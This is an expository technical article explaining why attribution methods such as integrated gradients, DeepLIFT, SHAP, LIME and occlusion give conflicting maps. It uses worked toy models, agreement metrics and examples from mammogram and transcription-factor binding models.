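# Disagreement among attribution methods on breast images and genomic data

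## How attribution methods turn a prediction into a map

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel of an X-ray image or a letter of a DNA sequence, by its importance to one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The scores, laid out over the image or sequence, form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. Researchers need these methods because a modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers reveals almost nothing about why a particular image scored high. Dozens of attribution methods have appeared over roughly a decade, and two methods applied to the same model and input often pick out different pixels or letters as important.

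Breast imaging and genomics are useful fields for studying this disagreement because both have external records to compare with an attribution map. Radiologists outline lesions, and biologists keep databases of the sites where proteins bind DNA.

### Two models and the numbers they receive

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) trained convolutional neural networks to tell malignant from benign lesions on digitized film mammograms. These networks slide small learned filters over an image in successive layers and output a malignancy score for each view of a breast. The attribution map is supposed to show where in the breast that score came from. If it highlights the lesion, readers usually take this as evidence that the score is based on the cancer and not on, say, a mark at the edge of the film.

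For DNA, Schreiber (2026), in *Tangermeme*, trained a type of network called BPNet to predict where and how strongly the protein MYC binds along a stretch of 2,114 letters. MYC is a transcription factor, a protein that binds DNA at a short recurring pattern, its motif, and helps to control which genes are active. The map should show whether the letters that produced the prediction belong to the MYC motif or to something else nearby. Schreiber compared the BPNet model with Beluga, an older network that also predicts MYC binding. The attributions for BPNet fell almost entirely on MYC motifs, while those for Beluga fell on many motifs that are also associated with open, accessible DNA. Attribution maps are now used to build reference works too. Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025), in *JASPAR 2026*, used attribution scores to extract motifs from 1,259 BPNet models covering 240 human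 transcription factors.

Both kinds of input reach the network as numbers. A greyscale mammogram is a rectangular grid with one brightness value per pixel. DNA letters have no natural numerical scale, so most models use one-hot encoding. As Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, explain, each letter becomes four numbers, a single one and three zeros, which avoids implying any order among A, C, G and T. A sequence of $L$ letters becomes a grid of four rows and $L$ columns. The MYC motif CACGTG fills six of those columns:

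| | C | A | C | G | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Real binding sites vary more than this, so the JASPAR database stores a motif as a position frequency matrix. This matrix has the same shape as the one-hot grid, but each column holds the shares of A, C, G and T at that position among known sites. Some DNA language models don't use a one-hot grid. DNABERT-2, for instance, takes variable-length chunks of sequence as input, so an analyst has to spread each chunk's score over its letters before comparing maps letter by letter.

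### Methods that use gradients

In this section, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is one of its values (a pixel, or one cell of the DNA grid) and $f(x)$ is the output under study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the formulas of the main methods into one notation, which this section largely follows. To illustrate the arithmetic, we use the toy model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(3,2)$, where the output is 6.

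**Gradient saliency** is the oldest gradient method. It scores each input value by the size of the output's derivative with respect to it:

$$\phi_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone changes a little. In the toy model the scores are 2 and 3. For a neural network, a single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives all the derivatives, so the method takes very little compute.

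On DNA, the gradient has values in all four rows of the grid, including the rows for absent letters, and this causes noise. The four entries of a column always add up to one in real data. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) pointed out that training therefore never constrains what the network does when all four entries rise together, and that the gradient picks up this arbitrary behaviour. They correct this by subtracting the mean of each column's gradient values. If the gradient for A, C, G and T is (5, 6, 5, 4), the corrected values are (0, 1, 0, −1). This removes the shared 5, which described a change that no DNA sequence can undergo. In the maps they examined, the gradient at about 5–15% of positions pointed more than 60 degrees away from the directions that real sequences allow.

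**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value it belongs to:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For one-hot DNA, the multiplication sets the scores for the three absent letters to zero, leaving one score per position. In the toy model, both features get a score of 6. Those scores add up to 12, which is twice the output. In general, the sum matches the output only if the model is linear.

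**Integrated gradients (IG)** repairs the sum. The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and follows a straight line from there to the real input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice a program builds a few dozen to a few hundred intermediate inputs, computes the gradient at each, averages, and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. Along the line the output's rate of change is the sum of the features' separate contributions, so integrating from end to end gives

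$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the toy features get 3 each, which add up to 6. Jaheen started from a black image and used between 64 and 512 steps, aiming for attributions that added up to within 5% of the change in the malignancy score. For DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20 steps from a grid of zeros, which corresponds to no sequence.

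**DeepLIFT** also measures from a baseline, but it compares the two inputs directly instead of moving between them in many small steps. It runs the network on both and records how much every internal unit changed. It then works backwards through the layers, using a multiplier for each connection to divide the change in the output among the units and finally among the input values. For example, some units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If such a unit's incoming signal is −1 for the baseline and 3 for the real input, its output rises from 0 to 3 while the signal rises by 4. The multiplier under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is therefore 3/4, whereas the ordinary gradient at the real input would be 1. The contributions again add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

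That sum can also be used to test the software. Schreiber found that common implementations fail without warning when a network contains an operation they do not recognize, and the only symptom is that the attributions no longer add up. Genomics has no settled baseline. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* uses a grid of zeros. Of two studies of the transcription factor CTCF, *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* uses a row of Ns (the symbol for an unknown letter), and *DARDN* uses the average letter frequency at each position.

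**Grad-CAM** works on an inner layer of a convolutional network and is the usual choice for medical images. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each the response of one learned filter across the image. Grad-CAM averages the output's gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values:

$$M=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_kA^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

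Here $u$ and $v$ run over the $Z$ cells of the grid. A program then stretches the result to the size of the image, which produces the smooth blobs seen in published heat maps. In Jaheen's mammograms, each grid cell covered about 6 mm of breast. Grad-CAM has no completeness property at the pixel level.

### Methods that change the input and watch the output

Gradient methods require access to the model's internals. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with perturbation methods, which only require running the model on altered inputs. A hospital could use perturbation methods on a vendor's closed product.

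**Occlusion** covers one patch $p$ of the image at a time and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with patch }p\text{ replaced})$$

The analyst has to choose the size of the patch and what replaces it. Jaheen moved a 12.5-mm window in 6-mm steps and blurred the area under it. In the toy model, setting either feature to zero lowers the output by the full 6.

**In silico mutagenesis (ISM)** applies the same idea to DNA. As the review *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* describes, the program replaces each letter with every alternative and records how the prediction changes. For letter $a$ at position $l$, the score is $f(x_{l\to a})-f(x)$, and an analyst can summarize the three scores at a position by their mean or the largest. Majdandzic and colleagues note that ISM needs no gradient correction because every altered input is itself a valid DNA sequence. However,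 ISM is slow, since a sequence of 2,114 letters with three alternatives each requires 6,342 predictions for one map. In one demonstration, Schreiber mutated only a 35-letter window around the motif to save time.

**LIME** fits a simple model around one prediction. For an image, it first cuts the picture into segments of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then switches random subsets of segments off, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a linear formula $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz_i$ to the results, where $z_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimizes

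$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

in which $x_z$ is the altered image, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated formulas. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. Every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so the segmentation fixes the outline of anything the map can show.

**SHAP** takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in the full set $D$,

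$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The formula adds the features one by one and averages, over all possible orders, how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added. In the toy model with a zero baseline, the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 6, so each averages 3, the same as under IG. The exact sum runs over $2^d$ subsets and becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, as Sarpong and Commey note, so practical versions approximate it. KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular choice of weights. DeepLIFT/SHAP, common in genomics, averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, often shuffled copies of the sequence. Gradient SHAP does something similar with gradients.

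**RISE** hides random parts of the image many times over and credits each pixel with the outputs of the runs in which it stayed visible:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f\big(x\text{ under mask }z^{(n)}\big)\,z_i^{(n)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 where mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ visible, and $q$ is the probability that a pixel stays visible. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, report that methods of this type take thousands of runs per microscope slide. They also warn that a blanked-out patch looks like no tissue at all and distorts the attribution. This warning also applies to occlusion and LIME.

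| Method | What it needs | Grain of the map | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input | Gradients | Pixel or letter | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, a baseline | Pixel or letter | Typically 20 to 300 gradient steps |
| DeepLIFT | Access to every layer, a baseline | Pixel or letter | One pass for each input, one backward |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at a convolutional layer | Cell of that layer | One backward pass |
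| Occlusion | Outputs, a window, a fill-in | Window and step size | One run per window position |
| In silico mutagenesis | Outputs | Letter | Three runs per letter |
| LIME | Outputs, a segmentation, a fill-in | Segment | One run per random mask |
| SHAP | Outputs or gradients, a baseline, often a segmentation | Segment, or pixel and letter in the gradient versions | $2^d$ runs if exact, far fewer with sampling |
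| RISE | Outputs, random masks | Roughly the size of a mask cell | Thousands of runs |

In the toy model, gradient saliency ranks the second feature above the first, while IG and SHAP give them equal scores. The arithmetic is correct in each case; the methods disagree because each formula measures a different quantity.

### Putting a number on agreement

The raw scores of two methods are rarely on the same scale, so researchers compare which parts score highest and in what order. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, built a set of agreement measures on this basis after interviewing data scientists. Most of these measures start from the $k$ highest-scoring parts of each map. Suppose the top three letters are 2, 5 and 6 in one map and 2, 6 and 9 in another. The maps share two of their top three letters, so the top-$k$ overlap is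 2/3. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared letters by the number of distinct letters in the two sets combined, which gives 2/4. The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared letters by the sum of the two set sizes, which gives 4/6, and it always equals the top-$k$ overlap when both sets are the same size. If letter 6 raises the prediction in one map and lowers it in the other, only letter 2 counts towards sign agreement, which falls to 1/3.

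Readers easily misjudge the Jaccard index because its denominator includes the unshared items from both lists. Two lists of 20 letters with 13 in common share well over half their members, yet their Jaccard index is 13/27, or 0.48.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole map. It ranks all $n$ parts in each map and computes

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$ and no ranks are tied. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In a long DNA sequence most letters matter little, and their order, which may be close to noise, weighs heavily in the figure. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, who compared methods on models of protein binding, reported both Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index of the top 20 letters. They worked with absolute scores, which rules out any check of signs.

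Each of these numbers means little without its chance level, the value that random maps would produce. If two maps each mark 20 of an image's 100 squares at random, any square in the first map has a 20% chance of also being in the second, so on average the maps share 4 squares, a fifth of what each has marked. In general, two random sets that each cover a fraction $p$ of the input share, on average, a fraction $p$ of their members. Two maps that each shade half of a breast at random will therefore agree on about half of the shaded area, even though neither contains any information.

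| Measure, for two sets of $k$ parts out of $n$, with $p=k/n$ | Value for random maps |
|---|---|
| Top-$k$ overlap, Dice | $p$ |
| Jaccard | about $p/(2-p)$ |
| Sign agreement, if plus and minus are equally likely | $p/2$ |
| Rank agreement (same part at the same rank) | $1/n$ |
| Spearman correlation | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (same order within a pair of parts) | 1/2 |

The top 20 letters in a window of 512 make up a fraction $p = 0.039$ of the input. For maps of this size, Han and Kim (2026) give the chance level of the Jaccard index as 0.020 in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*. They put scores with different chance levels on one scale using $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, where $s$ is the score and $\pi$ its chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. An overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if each map covers half the input, but 0.58 if each covers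 20 letters out of 512.

The correction can also show that an overlap that looks low is well above chance. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compares DeepLIFT scores with those of Sharpr, a different analysis of the same laboratory measurements. Of the 51,730 motif sites that at least one method flagged as significant, both flagged 10,556, or 20.4%. If the methods were independent, they would have shared only about 2,600.

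Evenly scattered marks are an easy baseline to beat, though, because many DNA datasets centre each window on the binding site. Han and Kim calculated how this affects the overlap expected by chance between a map's best stretch and the annotated motif. For a motif of length $L$ in a window of $N$ letters, even scattering gives $L/(N-L+1)$, which is 0.0385 for CTCF. Knowing only where motifs tend to lie in the window raises this to 0.0697. Similarly, if two maps both favour the middle of the window, their agreement will exceed $p$ even if neither reflects anything in the sequence.

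### Faithful, plausible, stable

A map can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what an expert or a database marks as relevant. Innani and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction for pathology, using the terms "causal validity" and "causability". They test causal validity by checking whether covering the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability by checking whether a pathologist recognizes the highlighted structure as a reason for the diagnosis. If a cancer classifier has learned to rely on the edge of the slide, a map that highlights the edge is faithful but implausible. The reverse case is more dangerous because the map looks correct. Jaheen notes that a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something elsewhere.

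Zhou and colleagues delete high-scoring letters from the sequence to test whether the model relies on them, and separately compare the scores with known binding sites to test whether they match the biology. Agreement between methods doesn't establish either, because two maps can share the same mistake.

Conflict between methods also differs from instability, in which one method gives different maps after a small change to the input or after retraining. Raw gradients are prone to instability when the input changes, and Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberate tampering produced a different map while barely changing the prediction. To measure the effect of retraining, Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict height from the same genetic data, changing only the random order in which the networks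 saw the participants. With each of four attribution methods, the score of a typical genetic variant varied across the ten networks by 40 to 50% of its mean. Han and Kim retrained a model for the transcription factor GATA1 five times and measured how well IG recovered the motif, with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect. IG scored 0.48 or 0.49 in three runs and 0.32 and 0.27 in the other two, although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

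Such variation may not come from the attribution method. Two equally accurate networks may have learned to use different letters, in which case faithful maps of them should differ. A fair comparison of methods therefore explains the same output of the same trained model on the same input. The classifier in *DARDN* has one output for CTCF sites common to many cell types and another for sites gained in cancer, so the same letter can have a positive score on the map for one output and a negative score on the map for the other.

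## Why two correct calculations can give different maps

Gradient saliency and IG already gave different scores for the toy model $x_1x_2$. With three features, two correct calculations can rank the features in opposite orders.

### A worked example

Take the model

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)+0.3\,x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$, where the output is 1.3. Read $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two copies of one motif in a DNA sequence, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and $x_3$ as a weaker motif of another kind. The first term reaches its ceiling of 1 as soon as one copy is present, so the second copy adds nothing.

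Gradient saliency depends only on how the output changes very near the input. There, $x_1+x_2$ is close to 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either copy doesn't affect the output. The scores are $(0,0,0.3)$. Occluding one feature at a time gives the same scores. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero leaves $x_1+x_2=1$, which is still enough to reach the ceiling, so only removing $x_3$ lowers the output, by 0.3.

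IG from the baseline $(0,0,0)$ follows the points $(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$. The sum $x_1+x_2=2\alpha$ stays below the ceiling until $\alpha=1/2$, so the derivative with respect to each copy is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha=0.5,\qquad \phi_3=\int_0^1 0.3\,d\alpha=0.3$$

These scores add up to 1.3, as completeness requires. They also reverse the ranking, with $x_3$ first under saliency and occlusion but last under IG. If tied features share their average rank, Spearman's correlation between the two maps is −1, the lowest possible value.

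If we keep IG and change only the baseline, to $(1,0,0)$, a sequence that already contains the first copy, the output at the baseline is 1. The first copy scores zero because it doesn't change along the path $(1,\alpha,\alpha)$. The second also scores zero because the sum never drops below the ceiling. The scores are again $(0,0,0.3)$, and they correctly add up to the remaining difference of 0.3.

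| Calculation at $(1,1,1)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| IG, DeepLIFT (Rescale) or exact SHAP, baseline $(0,0,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| IG, baseline $(0.25,0.25,0)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| IG, baseline $(1,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A much smaller shift of baseline can flip the ranking. With the baseline $(b,b,0)$, each copy gets $0.5-b$ for $b < 0.5$, so $x_3$ ranks first once $b$ exceeds 0.2.

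Biologists know the arrangement in the first term well. In *Redundancy and the Evolution of Cis-Regulatory Element Multiplicity*, multiple binding sites count as redundant if at least one of them can disappear without affecting the gene's function. Trained networks can learn something similar. *Global importance analysis* describes a network that predicts how strongly the protein RBFOX1 binds RNA, and for that network one intact copy of the motif UGCAUG is enough for a high score. (This doesn't prove that a second copy would add nothing, which is the other half of the condition.)

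### Saturation

The flat stretch in the example is a case of saturation, in which the output no longer responds to a feature because other features already suffice. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the current form of DeepLIFT, uses a small network equivalent to $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ to show that gradients and one-at-a-time perturbation both miss such features. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is sufficient, an ISM map can therefore be blank over both, and a reader could conclude that the model ignores the motif. Deleting both copies together would show that the model uses it. The same could happen on a mammogram if a mass and a cluster of calcium specks were each enough to produce a high malignancy score.

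*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced IG, turned this complaint into a formal requirement called Sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient can violate this requirement even for a function of one variable. For example, $1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is therefore zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x=0$.

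IG avoids the problem by collecting gradients from the part of the path where the output still rises. In the worked example, the flat part contributes zero, but a real network's gradients may not be zero where its output levels off. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much these gradients affect the scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1, into random 200-letter sequences and trained a network to detect which motifs were present. When a sequence held several TAL1 motifs, DeepLIFT divided the importance of TAL1's presence among them, much as IG gives each copy 0.5 above. A sequence with three copies can therefore have three modest peaks where a sequence with one copy has a single tall one, for the same prediction.

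### When the methods coincide

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared five methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG), DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, one-at-a-time occlusion, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value back through the network layer by layer. They found that all five give identical scores when the baseline is zero and the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

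Their proof uses a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. A method has it if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores of the set add up to the drop in output when all $n$ are set to zero together. Occlusion satisfies this for $n=1$ by construction. Completeness is the same property with $n$ equal to the total number of features. The worked example shows why no method can have it for every $n$:

| Features set to zero | Actual drop | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of IG scores, zero baseline |
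|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The first row requires a score of 0 for $x_1$ and, by symmetry, for $x_2$, but the third requires the two scores to add up to 1, so one score per feature cannot meet both requirements. A single list of scores cannot fully describe how a nonlinear model behaves, and each method describes a different part of that behaviour.

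Ancona and colleagues found the same trade-off in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, IG gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels from highest to lowest score, occlusion's ranking had the larger effect at first, but IG's had the larger effect after about 20 deletions. One pixel in the middle may have little effect even though many together have a large one. The researchers concluded that occlusion is better at describing each feature in isolation, and IG at capturing the combined effect of features.

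Plain gradient saliency differs from this group even for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the second investment is the better place for the next dollar. The contributions to the total are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so the first investment produced most of the money. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contributions a global one, though both concern a single input.

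The difference between a gradient and a gradient multiplied by the input matters more for mammograms than for DNA. In a one-hot grid, the letter that is present has the value 1, so multiplying by the input leaves its gradient unchanged. Pixels vary in brightness, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel zero attribution no matter how much brightening it would change the malignancy score.

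### Approximating the model over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into one scheme, among them gradient saliency, gradient times input, IG, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. Each fits a linear formula $g$ to the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

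Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal Z$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. Han and colleagues call $\mathcal Z$ the neighbourhood. Gradient saliency uses vanishingly small random noise, and IG uses points on the line from zero to the input. In both cases $g$ has to match the slope of $f$. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, with different weights on the combinations, and $g$ has to match the output of $f$.

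In the worked example, every point in the neighbourhood of gradient saliency lies on the flat stretch, while half of IG's points lie below it, so IG's average slope is 0.5. Changing the neighbourhood can also reverse the ranking within one method. Suppose a simple version of LIME keeps each feature on independently with probability $q$. If $x_1$ is on, the first term is always 1. If $x_1$ is off, the term equals 1 only when $x_2$ is on, which has probability $q$. The fitted coefficient for each copy is therefore $1-q$. At $q=0.5$ the coefficients are $(0.5,0.5,0.3)$, the same as IG from zero. At $q=0.9$, where most altered inputs stay close to the original, they are $(0.1,0.1,0.3)$. The order changes at $q=0.7$.

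Han and colleagues proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for this scheme. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation that is accurate on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least $d$. In the worked example, $d$ is 0.25 if each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the error is the absolute difference. The formula behind gradient saliency, $1+0.3x_3$, is exact near $(1,1,1)$ but off by 1 at $(0,0,0)$. When the model is linear, $d$ is zero, so the theorem does not imply any error.

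It follows that asking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood has no answer. The scheme does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, however.

### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024) argued in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. They sorted the methods for neural networks into four groups: plain gradients; methods with a built-in baseline, such as gradient times input; methods with a baseline the user picks, such as IG and DeepLIFT; and methods that average over many baselines to approximate Shapley values.

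One comparison used data generated from known formulas. In one formula, a feature with an average value of 2 added its own value to the outcome. The feature's average contribution was about 2 when measured from zero and about 0 when measured from its mean. An analyst who ranks features by the size of their scores would call it important in the first case and negligible in the second, even though the network was the same.

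They then trained networks on 12 features with known effects, repeated this 200 times, and correlated each method's scores with the true effects across 1,000 test cases. IG and DeepLIFT, with the feature means as baseline, did about as well as the Shapley-based methods, and both groups' scores correlated strongly with the true effects. Plain gradients measured contributions badly, with negative correlations in some settings, but they were good at detecting which features were relevant. In a separate task where 10 of 20 features had no effect, gradients separated the useful features from the useless ones almost perfectly for linear effects.

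The experiments support the claim about baselines only for a narrow class of models. Koenen and Wright used only fully connected networks and additive formulas, in which each feature acts on its own, and the features were uncorrelated. In an additive model, any two methods that are complete and treat each feature's term separately must give the same scores if they share a baseline. Their scores can differ only when their baselines do, so the setup nearly guarantees the conclusion.

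That guarantee no longer holds when features interact. For example, the model $\min(x_1,x_2)$ gives a positive output only when both features are positive. At $(3,2)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, IG gives all the credit to the second feature, $(0,2)$, because that feature is the smaller one along the whole path. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same result. Exact SHAP splits the credit into $(1,1)$, because either feature alone leaves the output at 0. RevealCancel, a second DeepLIFT rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, also gives $(1,1)$. All four calculations satisfy completeness and use the same baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues found this problem in their DNA simulation, where IG and the Rescale rule occasionally missed the TAL1 motif in sequences that the network had to recognize as containing both motifs.

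### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The result is often cited, sometimes loosely. Completeness here allows a baseline distribution $\mu$, with the model's average output over $\mu$ replacing $f(x')$. Linearity means that for an additive model $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the same score as it would from $f_j$ alone. IG (under mild smoothness conditions) and SHAP have both properties.

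Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$, a radius $\delta>0$, a baseline distribution $\mu$, and two candidate behaviours $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, which describe how the output might vary as feature $j$ moves between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$. One could be rising and the other falling. Let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ be the sets of models in the class under study that follow each behaviour when only feature $j$ moves. The theorem has two conditions:

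1. Feature $j$ can take every value in some wider interval around $[x_j-\delta,\,x_j+\delta]$, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on the part of the wider interval outside the inner one.
2. The model class is rich enough to contain every function that follows the chosen behaviour inside the inner interval and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

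Now let $h$ be any rule that takes the attribution scores, and nothing else about the model, and returns the probability of deciding for $g^{(1)}$. Its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct decision over all models in $\mathcal F^{(0)}$, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models in $\mathcal F^{(1)}$. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

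A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing.

Suppose a model has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B climbs from 0 to 1.1 at $x=0.9$ and then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1)-f(0)=1$ in both models. Near the input, A rises and B falls, so the score can't be used to tell whether a model is rising or falling there. The general proof constructs similar pairs by changing the model far from the input until the score reaches the desired value.

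The theorem in this work applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. The models in its proof are additive, so all such methods give them the same score, but the user still can't infer anything about the behaviour in question from that agreement. Sarpong and Commey, in their taxonomy of attribution methods, cite the work for a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement mathematically unavoidable.

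The result also doesn't apply to gradient saliency. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes considered are small enough. The result doesn't rule out testing for sensitivity by running the model, either. For 10 features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities of a given size with no false alarms.

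The guarantee fails in the worst case over all models in a rich class, so the methods may do better on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, training ten networks on each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, and it is harder to tell whether one pixel matters than whether a whole lesion does.

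The theorem applies less directly to DNA. It assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a cell in a one-hot grid has only two. The natural neighbourhood of a DNA sequence is the set of sequences that differ from it by one letter, and ISM runs the model on all of them.

Two related results are easy to confuse with this one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to conclude that an explanation of one prediction provides no information about a complex model's decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of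 features without ties, not that scores add up. One solution is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble of models and report ties between interchangeable features. That theorem concerns rankings that are unstable because features are correlated, while the conflicts in this section arise with one fixed model.

### The choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey trace conflicts between methods to five choices that researchers often leave unstated when they publish maps. The last column of the table shows each choice applied to a small model from this section.

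| Choice | What it settles | Where it matters | Effect in a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP | Unequal or equal scores when features occur together |
| Baseline | What the input is compared with | IG, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | $x_3$ ranks last from $(0,0,0)$, first from $(1,0,0)$ |
| Path | The route from baseline to input | IG and its variants | $(0.5,0.5,0.3)$ on a straight line, $(1,0,0.3)$ if $x_1$ rises first |
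| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion, RISE | LIME's ranking changes at $q=0.7$ |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides the credit | DeepLIFT, LRP | $(0,2)$ or $(1,1)$ for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(3,2)$ |

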